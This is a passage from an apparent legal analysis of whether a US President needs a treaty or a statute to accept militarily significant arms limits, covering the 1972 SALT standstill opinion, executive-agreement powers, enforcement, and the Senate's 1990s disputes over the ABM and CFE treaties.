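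Civilian goods with military uses are harder still. A cargo ship can carry tanks in wartime, and a civilian factory can switch to making shells. If these counted as armaments, so would much of the economy. A binding limit on them could still restrict the armed forces indirectly, as a limit on an ingredient can, but a lawyer would have to show that the military depends on the goods and has no good substitute. Bunn and Rhinelander's view of the plutonium agreement suggests that they would have been reluctant to accept this argument, since plutonium for weapons is much closer to an armament than a cargo ship is.

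### "In a militarily significant manner"

Congress did not specify who decides whether a limit is militarily significant. In practice the executive branch decides first, because it drafts the agreement and chooses its legal form. Under the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, officials choosing between a treaty and another form of agreement should consider past American practice and the preference of Congress, among other factors. Congress can respond to a choice it dislikes by passing a law or withholding money. Bunn and Rhinelander recognized this as a weakness of arms control without treaties.

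The President's opinion on whether a limit is significant probably isn't legally conclusive. In the section on information for the Secretary of State, Congress covered certain programs if an agency or the Secretary "believes" they may significantly affect arms control policy, but it used no such word in the approval requirement. A critic can therefore argue that a limit is significant even if the President sincerely disagrees.

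The Act doesn't provide a measure either. The same section on information applies to weapons programs with an estimated total cost above $250 million or an annual cost above $50 million, but Congress set no comparable threshold for the approval requirement. There appears to be no published official test elsewhere, though the committee reports behind the 1994 law might contain an explanation. The State Department's significance criterion for international agreements doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns whether a promise is important enough to count as an agreement, and an agreement can be politically important without affecting military power.

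On the narrow reading, a limit is militarily significant only if it changes what the armed forces can accomplish or shifts the balance with a rival. The argument for this reading is that "significant" has to exclude something, and that Congress would have written "more than trivial" if it had meant only that. On the broad reading, any limit that makes commanders change their plans is militarily significant. The Senate's description of the 1994 provisions as a way to improve congressional oversight supports this reading, because a high threshold would have weakened that oversight.

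Comparison with a rival's forces can't be the only test of military significance. In its START II resolution, the Senate wanted the President to prevent a "strategic imbalance" in which Russia had so many more warheads that American security was in danger. Bunn and Rhinelander thought this might be a good test for parallel cuts made without a treaty. As a measure of military significance, though, it would exclude too much. If both countries destroyed nine tenths of their warheads, the balance between them might not change, but the cut would clearly be significant.

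Congress referred to limits "in a militarily significant manner", so the way a limit works matters as well as its size. Giving up two satellites that guide the whole missile force could matter more than scrapping two thousand old trucks. Small limits can also add up. The 1994 law that introduced the phrase also requires reports on the "aggregate military significance" of certain violations by foreign governments of their promises against spreading nuclear weapons, as GovInfo's text shows. Although that provision concerns a different subject, it shows that Congress could consider military significance cumulatively. A President who divided one large cut into ten small agreements would have a weak case for treating each one separately.

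A reasonable way to judge a limit on future weapons is to compare the forces the United States would probably have under the limit with those it would have without it, for as long as the limit lasts. The present arsenal is the wrong baseline, because a ban on a weapon the country doesn't have takes nothing away on the day it begins but could matter enormously ten years later. The comparison requires a forecast, and experts may disagree about it. The broader reading seems slightly better overall, because the 1994 amendment looks like an exemption for minor limits, but a court or a congressional committee would have little official material to guide it.

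### Four questions for a draft clause

A lawyer can put these questions to each clause of a proposed agreement:

1. **Would it create a legal duty for the United States?** This includes a duty from a binding unilateral declaration.
2. **Would it cut, cap, freeze or ban something?** Rules about communication, inspection or safe conduct normally don't, but a rule on use or movement might if it takes away a real military capability.
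3. **Does the restriction fall on the American armed forces or their armaments?** If it falls on something else, such as a factory or a material, would it still limit what the military can have?
4. **Would the limit matter militarily?** The comparison is with the forces the country would otherwise have while the limit lasts.

The Act requires a treaty or a statute for the clause if the answer to all four questions is yes. A clear no to any of them takes the clause outside that requirement, though other laws may still apply.

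Suppose the United States has 400 launchers for long-range, ground-based missiles, and a draft agreement with a rival reads: "Each Party shall possess no more than 300 such launchers." The words "Party" and "shall" point to a legal duty, and the clause sets a cap. The launchers belong to the armed forces and are built to fire weapons. Losing a quarter of them would almost certainly be militarily significant, unless the military had already planned to scrap a hundred obsolete ones and did not want to replace them. The President would therefore need approval by treaty or statute.

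Small changes to the draft can alter the answer. If the clause read "The participants intend to possess no more than 300 launchers", and both governments confirmed that they did not intend it to be legally binding, the President could accept it without a treaty or statute, even though the United States might destroy a hundred launchers as a result.

If the binding cap were 600 instead of 300, the United States would not have to eliminate any launchers, but the clause would still be a limit. Its significance would depend on how long it lasted. A one-year cap would hardly matter if American factories could not build 200 more launchers in that time. A twenty-year cap might block an expansion that the military wanted.

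A binding promise to give a day's notice before moving a launcher would probably need no approval, because it regulates conduct and leaves the force intact. A complete ban on moving launchers probably would need approval if the missiles depended on movement to survive an attack.

Finally, suppose the cap also counted private launch pads for commercial satellites. These are not armaments in the ordinary sense, so the rule would probably not apply to a limit on them alone. It could apply if the military launched its own missiles from the same pads and had nowhere else to launch them.

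## Can the President make a binding arms agreement alone in spite of the rule?

The President probably can't make a binding arms agreement alone if the limit is militarily significant and the President never seeks approval. The best authority for the President is OLC's June 1972 opinion, but it defends only a temporary promise to respect arms limits that Nixon was already sending to Congress. A President who wanted to go further would have to argue that the approval requirement doesn't cover agreements based on the Constitution alone, or that Congress had no power to impose it. Neither argument is very strong, but a President who signed such an agreement might never have to defend it in court.

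### The standstill of 1972

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The ABM Treaty allowed each country missile defenses at only two sites. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, for five years. In a letter to Nixon on 10 June, the State Department (1972) recommended sending the treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for a joint resolution.

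Approval would take months, and either country could have used the time to build what the agreements would soon forbid. The negotiators had already dealt with this in an exchange reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). On 6 May the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that both sides would "in fact observe the obligations" of the two agreements from the day of signature. Two weeks later the American delegation agreed in principle, on the understanding that neither country would do anything the agreements prohibited before they took effect, unless one of them gave notice that it did not intend to go ahead with approval. The Soviet delegation accepted this, and the result became known as the Standstill Agreement.

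The United States gave up little under the standstill. The State Department counted 1,054 American land-based launchers in operation and none under construction, while the Soviet Union had about 1,618 in operation or being built. The Interim Agreement's freeze on starting new launchers was due to begin on 1 July, so the standstill brought it forward by five weeks, which mostly restricted the Soviet Union. The main American sacrifice was a missile defense complex near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The ABM Treaty let the United States keep a similar complex in North Dakota but not both, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered work at Malmstrom to stop.

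At that point neither the Senate nor Congress had approved anything. On a literal reading of the 1961 proviso, the United States had accepted an obligation to limit its armaments without a treaty or a statute.

### OLC's argument, step by step

The President's counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) about this orally. OLC replied on 12 June, more than two weeks after the standstill began, so it was defending something the government was already doing. It had not seen the text of the standstill and worked from a summary in the papers being prepared for Congress. OLC said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the standstill did not violate the proviso. It conceded that the other side had a "technical argument", but that argument is the literal reading of the proviso, so the opinion depends on OLC's reasons for not reading the proviso literally.

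OLC first argued from the proviso's purpose that Nixon was not acting alone, because he was asking Congress for approval. He had told Congress that agreements this important required a "full partnership" between the two branches. But the proviso allowed limits that legislation "authorized", and Congress had not yet authorized any when he asked.

Still, the standstill arguably protected Congress's choice, because Congress could have rejected the agreements without the Soviet Union having used the intervening months to get ahead. But the standstill did not expire if Congress refused or did nothing. It lasted until one of the governments gave notice, and the President would decide when the United States did so.

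A request for approval can stay pending for a very long time. The United States signed a later treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996 and has never ratified it. *Nuclear Arms Control by a Pen and a Phone* (Koplow 2015) describes several ways for the executive branch to put part of that treaty into effect alone. If a pending request were enough to satisfy the Act, a President could keep the country legally bound to an unapproved arms limit for decades. OLC's partnership argument is decent support for a standstill of a few months, but it is very weak when the standstill lasts thirty years.

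OLC next cited Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a country that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. The Convention was not yet in force in 1972, so OLC cited it as a statement of existing international custom. OLC described the standstill as an ordinary application of that custom, and cited Bunn's *Missile Limitation* on how often negotiators put such understandings in writing.

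But OLC treated the standstill as if it were the same as the customary duty, when it went well beyond it. Article 18 forbids acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose, whereas the standstill forbade everything the two agreements would prohibit. Another summer of construction at Malmstrom would have broken the standstill, but it would hardly have defeated the purpose of the ABM Treaty, which required the parties to dismantle any excess sites anyway. A rush to start hundreds of new missile silos, though, might have defeated the purpose of the Interim Agreement.

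Krauss (2012), in *A Legal Look Back in Time*, a law student's blog post, sees a conflict between the Act and the customary duty not to defeat a treaty after signing it. A President has to sign a treaty before sending it to the Senate, so if the Act forbids any obligation before the Senate consents, it forbids signing arms treaties at all. But Congress expressly allowed arms limits by treaty and must have expected Presidents to sign them. The Act is therefore best read as allowing whatever duty follows automatically from signature. This supports OLC's position, but only for the part of the standstill that Article 18 already required.

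For the rest, OLC had to rely on its argument that "pursuant to the treaty making power" covers temporary arrangements as well as finished treaties. It pointed to two customary tools of negotiation: the protocol, which records a stage in the talks, and the *modus vivendi*, which stands in for a treaty until the treaty is ready.

This fits the ABM Treaty better than the Interim Agreement, for which Nixon wanted a joint resolution instead of treaty approval. The proviso's exception for legislation had no loose phrase like "pursuant to"; it required legislation to authorize the limit. OLC did not discuss the difference. It could have answered that the two agreements were a package, since the Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, but that would stretch the treaty power to cover an agreement that the administration had chosen not to submit as a treaty.

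The argument also has no clear limit, because a President could describe almost any arms agreement as a temporary substitute for a future treaty. The Interim Agreement really was a temporary substitute, meant to hold the number of launchers steady while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty, yet the administration sent it to Congress instead of treating it as a *modus vivendi*.

Finally, OLC invoked a rule from an 1804 Supreme Court case about a ship called the *Charming Betsy*. Where the wording permits, courts read statutes so that they don't violate international law. The rule is a good reason to read the Act as allowing the duty that comes with signature. It doesn't extend to the additional promises in the standstill, because international law didn't require Nixon to make them. The United States would have broken no obligation if the Act had stopped him.

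### How much of the opinion survives the 1994 wording

The argument from Article 18 is about as strong as it was before the 1994 rewrite, because Presidents still have to sign arms treaties before the Senate can consider them, and signature still has consequences under customary law. The argument from "pursuant to" is weaker now that the statute cites the clause requiring the Senate's consent. The rewrite also leaves less room for the *Charming Betsy* rule, which applies only where the text allows more than one reading.

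The new wording helps the President in one respect. A President defending a similar standstill today could argue, as OLC could not in 1972, that it did not limit American arms "in a militarily significant manner". A pause of a few months at one unfinished site could plausibly be too small to count. This would probably be the President's best argument, but it would weaken the longer the pause lasted, or if the United States had more under construction than the other country.

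Another argument available in 1972, which OLC didn't use, was that the standstill might not be legally binding. Semenov had spoken of what the two sides would do "in fact", the Americans had agreed "in principle", and either government could leave by giving notice. None of this is conclusive, since binding agreements can also allow withdrawal on notice. But a State Department lawyer applying the present test might still have called the standstill a political commitment, which would have put it outside the rule. OLC could not weigh the wording because it had not seen it. A cautious administration could now avoid the problem by stating that its standstill creates no legal obligation.

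OLC opinions don't bind courts or Congress, but the executive branch has historically treated them as binding on itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The 1972 opinion therefore gives officials some legal support for observing a signed agreement while they seek approval. But OLC approved the standstill mainly because Nixon was submitting the agreements, so the opinion gives almost no support for observing an agreement that the President never intends to submit.

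### Does the rule reach agreements based on the Constitution alone?

A lawyer for a President who did not plan to seek approval would first argue that the words "any other Act" limit the rule to actions taken under a statute. An arms agreement that the President makes as Commander in Chief and chief diplomat rests on the Constitution, so on this reading the rule doesn't cover it.

Other statutes give this argument some support. In 2023 Congress provided that "the President shall not" withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of the Senate or Congress. A 1999 law bars the United States from joining the International Criminal Court except by treaty. As the Congressional Research Service quotes them, neither prohibition depends on where the President's authority comes from. Congress could have written the arms rule the same way. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to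 read general statutory language as restricting the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), it would not apply a general law on agency procedure to the President without an express statement from Congress.

The best reply is that the same sentence makes an exception for the President's treaty-making power. Presidents make treaties under the Constitution, not under a statute, so if the prohibition covered only actions under statutes, it would never have applied to treaties and the exception would have been unnecessary. Congress presumably thought the prohibition would otherwise cover actions based on constitutional power. Drafters do sometimes add unnecessary exceptions out of caution, and this one might have been meant for officials who use statutory powers while carrying out a treaty, but these explanations are less natural.

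The narrow reading also fits badly with the purpose that OLC found, because it would forbid arms limits that have some claim to statutory support while allowing those that have none.

OLC's 1972 analysis also suggests that the proviso applies to agreements based on the President's constitutional power. No statute authorized the standstill, so if the proviso did not apply to such agreements, OLC could have simply said so. Instead, it gave four reasons why the standstill was consistent with the proviso. The inference is limited, though, because the statute then said "any other law", and the Constitution is a kind of law. OLC may have thought the older phrase covered the President's constitutional powers without having any view about the current phrase.

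Relying on the gap also poses a practical problem. The Act, in GovInfo's text, puts the Secretary of State in charge of arms control talks, so an agreement the Secretary negotiated would arguably be an action under "this chapter", whatever authority the President claimed for concluding it. The President could answer that Congress only assigned the work to the Secretary, who does it under presidential direction, and did not supply the power to make the agreement. But to be safe, the President might have to keep the State Department out of the negotiations, which would be unusual for an arms agreement.

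The rule probably covers sole executive agreements, because the treaty exception and the rule's purpose are better evidence of its meaning than the change of one word in 1994. But the question isn't easy, and executive branch lawyers would have good reason to argue for the narrow reading if a President asked them to.

### The constitutional contest

Even if the rule applies, the President could argue that Congress had no power to impose it. Courts would almost certainly analyze that argument under *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of many of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a separate opinion that a President's power depends partly on what Congress has done, and the Court has since adopted the three categories he set out as its usual framework.

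| What Congress has done | Strength of the President's position | Example in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest: the President has the powers of both branches | A binding cap on missiles that a statute allows |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | A binding agreement to give notice of missile launches, if no statute addresses it |
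| Forbidden it | Weakest: the President can rely only on powers that Congress cannot restrict | A binding, militarily significant cap made without approval |

The argument about "any other Act" matters because it could move an arms agreement from the third category to the second, where a President needs only some constitutional power of his own. In the third, that power must be exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot regulate it at all.

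Presidents have very rarely won in the third category. The Supreme Court appears to have upheld a President's defiance of a foreign affairs statute for the first time in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem if they asked. The Court held that this interfered with the President's exclusive power to recognize foreign states. It also described that power narrowly and declined to endorse the executive branch's broader claim to exclusive control of diplomacy. A President defending an arms limit would therefore need a more specific power than a general responsibility for foreign affairs.

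A President acting alone would most obviously rely on the Commander in Chief power, which Presidents have used to make military agreements before. Between 1882 and 1896, the United States and Mexico agreed to let each other's forces cross the border in pursuit of Native American raiders. According to Justia's *Executive Agreements on the Sole Constitutional Authority of the President*, the Supreme Court later said that the President's power to admit foreign troops was "probably assumed to exist" from the role of Commander in Chief. Truman also used that role to cancel an aircraft carrier meant to carry nuclear bombers. These examples show that Presidents have some independent control over how American forces operate and what they are for. They don't show that the control is exclusive, since the border agreements conflicted with no Act of Congress and Truman cut a program without promising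 another country anything.

The executive branch has claimed exclusive powers over existing arms treaties. In June 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel (1996) objected to a bill that would have required the treaty procedure for certain changes to the ABM Treaty, including the addition of new parties. It said the bill intruded on the President's exclusive powers to interpret and execute treaties and to recognize foreign states. In 2020 it claimed that the President also has exclusive power to withdraw from treaties. A new arms limit is different because the President would not be interpreting, carrying out or leaving an existing treaty, and the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a share in making treaties.

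Congress, however, has some of its clearest constitutional powers here. It raises and funds the armed forces and makes rules for them. Under the test in *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway 2009), a President may not promise another country anything that the President could not do alone without the agreement. An agreement made by the President alone therefore cannot commit the country to spend money or go to war. Hathaway doesn't apply the test to arms limits, but it seems fairly clear that a President could not agree alone to a twenty-year cap of 300 launchers. A President can propose a smaller missile force and sometimes retire missiles early, but cannot stop Congress from paying for new ones next year, and the cap would commit the United States to stay within that limit whatever Congress decided.

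The President would have a better case for making a binding agreement alone if it limited operations rather than the size of the arsenal, because deciding where warships sail is much closer to the core of command than deciding how many the country may own. It is doubtful that the approval requirement covers a promise to keep the navy out of some sea, but if it does, a court would be most likely to find the requirement unconstitutional when applied to that kind of promise. The President would probably lose if the agreement were a binding cap on the size of the arsenal.

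### An unlawful agreement might still bind the country

Even if an American court found that the President lacked the authority to make the agreement alone, the United States might still be bound by it under international law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the international and domestic rules on treaties operate separately. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a country cannot escape a treaty because its officials broke domestic law in agreeing to it, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

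China or Russia could say that an American violation of the Act was not manifest. The reach of "any other Act" and the meaning of "militarily significant" are both open to argument, so a foreign government could reasonably have believed a President who said that no approval was needed. The United States would reply that the statute is public and that other governments have known for decades how the country approves arms treaties, but neither side would have an easy case.

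The agreement would be much weaker inside the United States. According to Hathaway, a federal statute generally overrides a conflicting agreement that a President made alone. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement that conflicted with an import law, although the Supreme Court later affirmed the result on other grounds. If Congress ordered the military to build more missiles than a President's agreement allowed, American courts would follow Congress, and the United States would be in breach of the agreement under international law.

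### Who could enforce the rule?

No court appears to have applied the approval requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists it among laws that restrict the President's power to change the country's international obligations, but cites no decision about it. An obscure case may exist, but most disputes over arms agreements have never reached a judgment on who had the power to make or end them.

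The closest cases concern withdrawal. When Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Four justices thought it raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

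Congress took a formal position in the 1961 Act, so dismissal on that ground is less likely. In an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport case, *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that deciding what a statute means and whether it is constitutional is ordinary judicial work, even when the subject is foreign policy. But the passport law was much easier to apply. To enforce the approval requirement, judges might have to decide whether a limit was militarily significant, perhaps by comparing the planned arsenal with the one that would otherwise exist in ten years. Courts can also dismiss a case as a political question if they have no workable legal standard for deciding it, and a government lawyer would argue that they have none here.

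Finding someone with the right to sue could be harder still. A plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Citizens who only want the government to obey the law don't qualify. Individual members of Congress usually don't either, because a President who bypasses Congress injures the institution rather than any one member. Thirty-one members challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), and the court dismissed the case.

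The Senate or the House would have a better claim if it voted to sue as a body, since it could argue that the President had nullified its vote. An early version of the 2023 NATO law included a procedure for authorizing such suits, but Congress dropped it from the final text. The approval requirement contains no provision on lawsuits.

A military contractor might also have trouble challenging the agreement in court, even though it would lose money if the President agreed to stop building its missile. OLC observed in 1972 that defense contracts are supposed to let the government terminate them for convenience. The government could argue that it was free to cancel the missile with or without the agreement, so striking down the agreement would not restore the contract. That argument would be less convincing if the President had publicly said that the agreement was the only reason for canceling.

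Enforcement therefore falls mostly to Congress, which usually acts through its control of funding. In the mid-1990s, Congress worried that the Clinton administration would change the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes three laws Congress passed in response. One required the treaty procedure for amendments, another restricted spending on a proposed agreement about which missile defenses the treaty covered, and a third required the President to report on whether new agreements changed the treaty in substance.

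Congress's control of spending is less useful against an arms limit than against most other agreements. Congress can refuse to pay for inspectors or for dismantling weapons, but a promise not to build a weapon costs nothing to keep. To defeat such a promise, Congress would have to fund the weapon and make sure that the President spent the money.

OLC argued in the second half of its 1972 opinion that the President could refuse to spend defense money Congress had appropriated. It thought most defense spending laws permitted spending without requiring it, and that historical practice supported withholding even mandatory funds for defense and foreign relations. Its examples included Truman's refusal in 1949 to spend $614 million that Congress had voted for a larger air force. That part of the opinion is now badly out of date because Congress restricted the practice in the Impoundment Control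 Act of 1974. A President who withheld money to keep an unapproved arms limit would probably break a second statute.

Reporting duties and hearings can expose an agreement, but they depend on the executive branch's cooperation. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration notified Congress of the withdrawal on the same day it notified the other parties, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the notice requirement unconstitutional. Some members protested, but Congress took no formal action. It could have held up nominations, cut funds or, in an extreme case, impeached the President, but each step needs a majority willing to act.

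The Senate has more leverage when the President needs its consent to something else. The Clinton administration maintained that a memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty did not need the Senate's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the Senate responded by consenting to a different treaty on the condition that the administration submit the memorandum.

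## Must approval be a treaty, or will a statute do?

A statute is enough under the Act, which allows arms limits to be approved either through the President's treaty-making power or by "further affirmative legislation". Many senators have nevertheless maintained that the Constitution reserves major arms limits to the Senate, and the Senate has included that view in its consent to nuclear treaties. The Senate can't change the Act by doing so, but a President who chose a statute would still need the Senate to pass it.

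The choice between a treaty and a statute affects who can stop an agreement. A treaty needs 67 senators if all hundred vote, while a bill usually needs 60 to end debate. A President who takes the statutory route needs about seven fewer senators but must also win over the House, which could be worthwhile. In 1997 Bunn and Rhinelander thought that legislative consent to treaties had become "extraordinarily difficult to obtain" in both Washington and Moscow.

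### OLC's 1996 opinion

On 25 November 1996, OLC told the legal adviser of the National Security Council in a memorandum that Congress could authorize the President by statute to change American obligations under an existing treaty, even an arms control treaty. This is harder to justify than approving a new agreement by statute, because the Senate has already consented to the old terms.

In *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), the Justice Department's OLC starts from the rule that Congress can override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later statute. The country remains bound toward its treaty partner, but the partner can agree to new terms. OLC thought the President's foreign affairs powers, combined with Congress's own, were sufficient to accept those terms for the United States.

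OLC listed some of Congress's powers to show that Congress had something to add. Congress can declare war, which may end a treaty. It can also make peace by legislation, as it did with Germany in 1921 after the Senate refused to consent to the Treaty of Versailles. OLC inferred that Congress could also authorize arms control agreements, since these promote peace. The inference is weak, because ending a war doesn't commit the country to limit its missile force for twenty years. OLC itself called it "at least arguable" that the war power extended that far. Congress's express powers to raise and fund the armed forces better support the conclusion.

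OLC then used the approval requirement as evidence of what the political branches accept. In 1961, and again in 1994, Congress had treated legislation as an alternative to a treaty for militarily significant arms limits. This can't settle the constitutional question, because Congress can't waive the Treaty Clause by statute. But the Senate, which would lose power if a statute could replace a treaty, voted for the alternative twice. The 1994 wording came from the Senate's own bill, so senators who believed that only a treaty would do could easily have deleted the other option.

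They might not have noticed what they were conceding. On that point OLC relied on Armen Vartian's "Approval of SALT Agreements by Joint Resolution of Congress", a 1980 article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, for the view that neither chamber in 1961 thought the clause infringed the Senate's treaty power. Vartian also described Congress's power to legislate on arms control as "nearly unlimited". The article appeared while the SALT II treaty was stalled in the Senate, and a joint resolution was a possible way around that obstacle. Vartian may have read the debates correctly, but OLC quoted no member of Congress from 1961, just as it had quoted none in 1972.

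OLC's examples are weaker than they first appear. It cited a 1990 study in which the Congressional Research Service found three political-military agreements since 1970 that Congress had approved by legislation. One was the SALT I Interim Agreement. The other two concerned American participation in an early-warning system and a peacekeeping force in the Sinai, and did not limit American weapons.

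Other government lawyers had reached the same conclusion before OLC did. In 1985 the House's lawyers advised that the United States could approve an arms accord by legislation, which would give the House a vote. Michael Matheson, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, wrote in 1988 that neither the Act nor the Constitution specified which route the President must choose. He added that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties.

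### The argument for the Senate alone

Opponents of approval by statute start with the Senate's two-thirds vote. If simple majorities in Congress can approve any agreement, a President never needs 67 senators, and a safeguard the framers wrote into the Constitution becomes optional. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, argued that the Treaty Clause's procedure is exclusive in a 1995 article that OLC cited but did not answer. OLC also quoted an older treatise by Westel Willoughby, who found it "almost too clear for argument" that Congress could neither create nor destroy international agreements.

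Taken strictly, this view would rule out much settled practice, including postal agreements since 1792 and many trade agreements. The United States also annexed Texas and Hawaii without Article II treaties. A more moderate version is that some commitments are so important that they must be treaties. Arms limits are good candidates, because they can restrict the country's defenses for decades and Presidents have nearly always submitted them as treaties.

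But the Constitution doesn't distinguish between agreements by importance, and the moderate version would awkwardly exclude Congress from arms agreements even though it raises and funds the armed forces. OLC's conclusion therefore seems right, though the record of arms treaties gives the Senate a better argument here than it has on trade. If a court accepted the Senate's argument, the Act's statutory route could not be used for any agreement that the Constitution required to be a treaty.

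### What the Senate declared

The U.S. Senate consented to START II on 26 January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. A declaration in its resolution of ratification, *START II Treaty* (1996), states that the Senate intends to consider militarily significant arms limits "only pursuant to the treaty power". The declaration repeats the wording of the Act's approval requirement almost exactly but omits the option of legislation.

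That was deliberate. In its report on the resolution, *START II Treaty* (1995), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that some executive officials persisted in the "mistaken belief" that majorities in both houses could approve such agreements. The committee had backed the resolution 18 to 0. Claiborne Pell, who had led the effort to pass the 1994 legislation that kept the statutory route, voted for it. But he was voting on a whole package of conditions and declarations, so his vote doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the statutory route.

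Senators had apparently used the formula already when consenting to arms treaties in the early 1990s. They returned to it in 2010 for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* used firmer wording, stating that agreements on militarily significant limits "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power". While the Senate had described in 1996 how it planned to act, the 2010 text described what the law allowed, and it contradicted the Act, which also allows approval by statute.

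The Senate can't repeal a statute by a declaration in a resolution of ratification, because it adopts that resolution alone. To change the Act, both houses must pass a bill, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

The Senate also made its broad claim about future arms agreements in declarations, which only "express the intent of the Senate". Both resolutions contain a stronger form, conditions that "shall be binding upon the President". The New START text has a third category, understandings, which the United States had to include in the document it gave Russia when ratifying. The committee used an understanding, not a declaration, to insist that any further treaty limits on missile defenses would need the Senate's consent.

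Another declaration in each resolution fits poorly with that claim. It reaffirms a principle from the Senate's 1988 consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the President may depart from the shared understanding of a treaty only with the Senate's consent or "the enactment of a statute". OLC cited this principle as a sign that the Senate accepted legislation as an alternative. The principle covers new interpretations of existing treaties, so it doesn't prove that the Senate would accept a new arms limit by statute. OLC also never mentioned the contrary evidence of the START II declaration, which the Senate had adopted only ten months earlier.

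Declarations do have some influence on the executive branch. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) records an assurance that officials would provide the briefings and reports requested in the declarations, as they had under earlier treaties. But briefings are easy for a President to provide, while giving up a legal route to approval could mean losing an agreement.

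The declarations matter more inside the Senate. They don't bind later senators, who could repeat them and still vote for a statute approving an arms limit. But 41 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, and a committee chairman can decline to take it up. Supporters of the statute would have to persuade some colleagues both that the agreement was good and that the Senate should give up a claim it had made for years.

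### The fight over the ABM and CFE treaties

The Senate pressed such a claim hard in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Clinton administration negotiated two changes to the ABM Treaty. The succession agreement made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties in the Soviet Union's place. The demarcation agreement was meant to separate defenses against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted, from defenses against shorter-range ones. The Heritage Foundation described it as exempting interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometers per second if neither side tested them against targets that were too fast or had too long a range.

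Senators John Warner and Malcolm Wallop sponsored section 232 of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress enacted in October 1994. The section provided that no agreement to "substantively modify" the ABM Treaty would bind the United States unless the President made it under the treaty-making power. It did not offer legislation as an alternative. Five months earlier, the same Congress had rewritten the approval requirement in the Arms Control and Disarmament Act and kept legislation as an alternative to a treaty. Congress evidently knew how to accept only a treaty, so it is very hard to treat the Arms Control and Disarmament Act's statutory option as a mistake.

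In February 1996 Congress was more flexible. Section 235 of the next defense authorization act barred spending to implement a demarcation agreement unless one of several conditions was met, including later approval by either a statute or a treaty.

The same dispute extended to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia later objected to the limits on its northern and southern flanks, and in May 1996 the treaty's thirty parties agreed to relax them in the Flank Document, which each party had to approve by 15 May 1997. The Clinton administration at first refused to send the document to the Senate, but agreed to in April 1997, about five weeks before the deadline.

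The Congressional Record's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997) shows how the Senate used that deadline. Senator Chuck Hagel said that during negotiations over a chemical weapons treaty, Jesse Helms, the Foreign Relations chairman, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, had persuaded the President to submit the Flank Document and the ABM demarcation agreement, but not the ABM succession agreement. So the committee attached condition 9, which said that before the Flank Document could take effect, the President had to promise to submit the succession agreement too.

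Warner argued that condition 9 merely told the President to obey section 232. Warner also argued that adding three countries to a treaty between two would change it in substance, because each new party could block future amendments. Joe Biden replied that the decision about which countries inherit a treaty belongs to the President, who recognizes foreign states. John Kerry called the condition "hostage-taking, pure and simple". Carl Levin thought it "probably unconstitutional but certainly unwise". Levin put into the Congressional Record (1997) a list of Soviet-era agreements, 35 by Levin's count, that the United States had continued with Ukraine without a Senate vote. All of these would be in doubt if succession needed the Senate's consent.

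Biden admitted that he did not have the votes to remove condition 9. He and Kerry supported the resolution anyway, since the deadline was the next day. The administration had not contested the condition, and Kerry predicted that this administration and its successors would "regret this day". In 2000 the Russian Duma made START II depend on American ratification of the two ABM agreements. The Senate never approved them, and START II never took effect.

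This history is a warning to a President who hopes to avoid the two-thirds vote, but the Senate's claim to a new agreement would be weaker, because both disputes were about changing treaties that the Senate had already approved. Even Kerry, who opposed condition 9, agreed that the Flank Document and the demarcation agreement needed the Senate's consent for that reason. A first agreement on a new subject, such as AI weapons, would not change an existing treaty.

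### Could "treaty" include an executive agreement?

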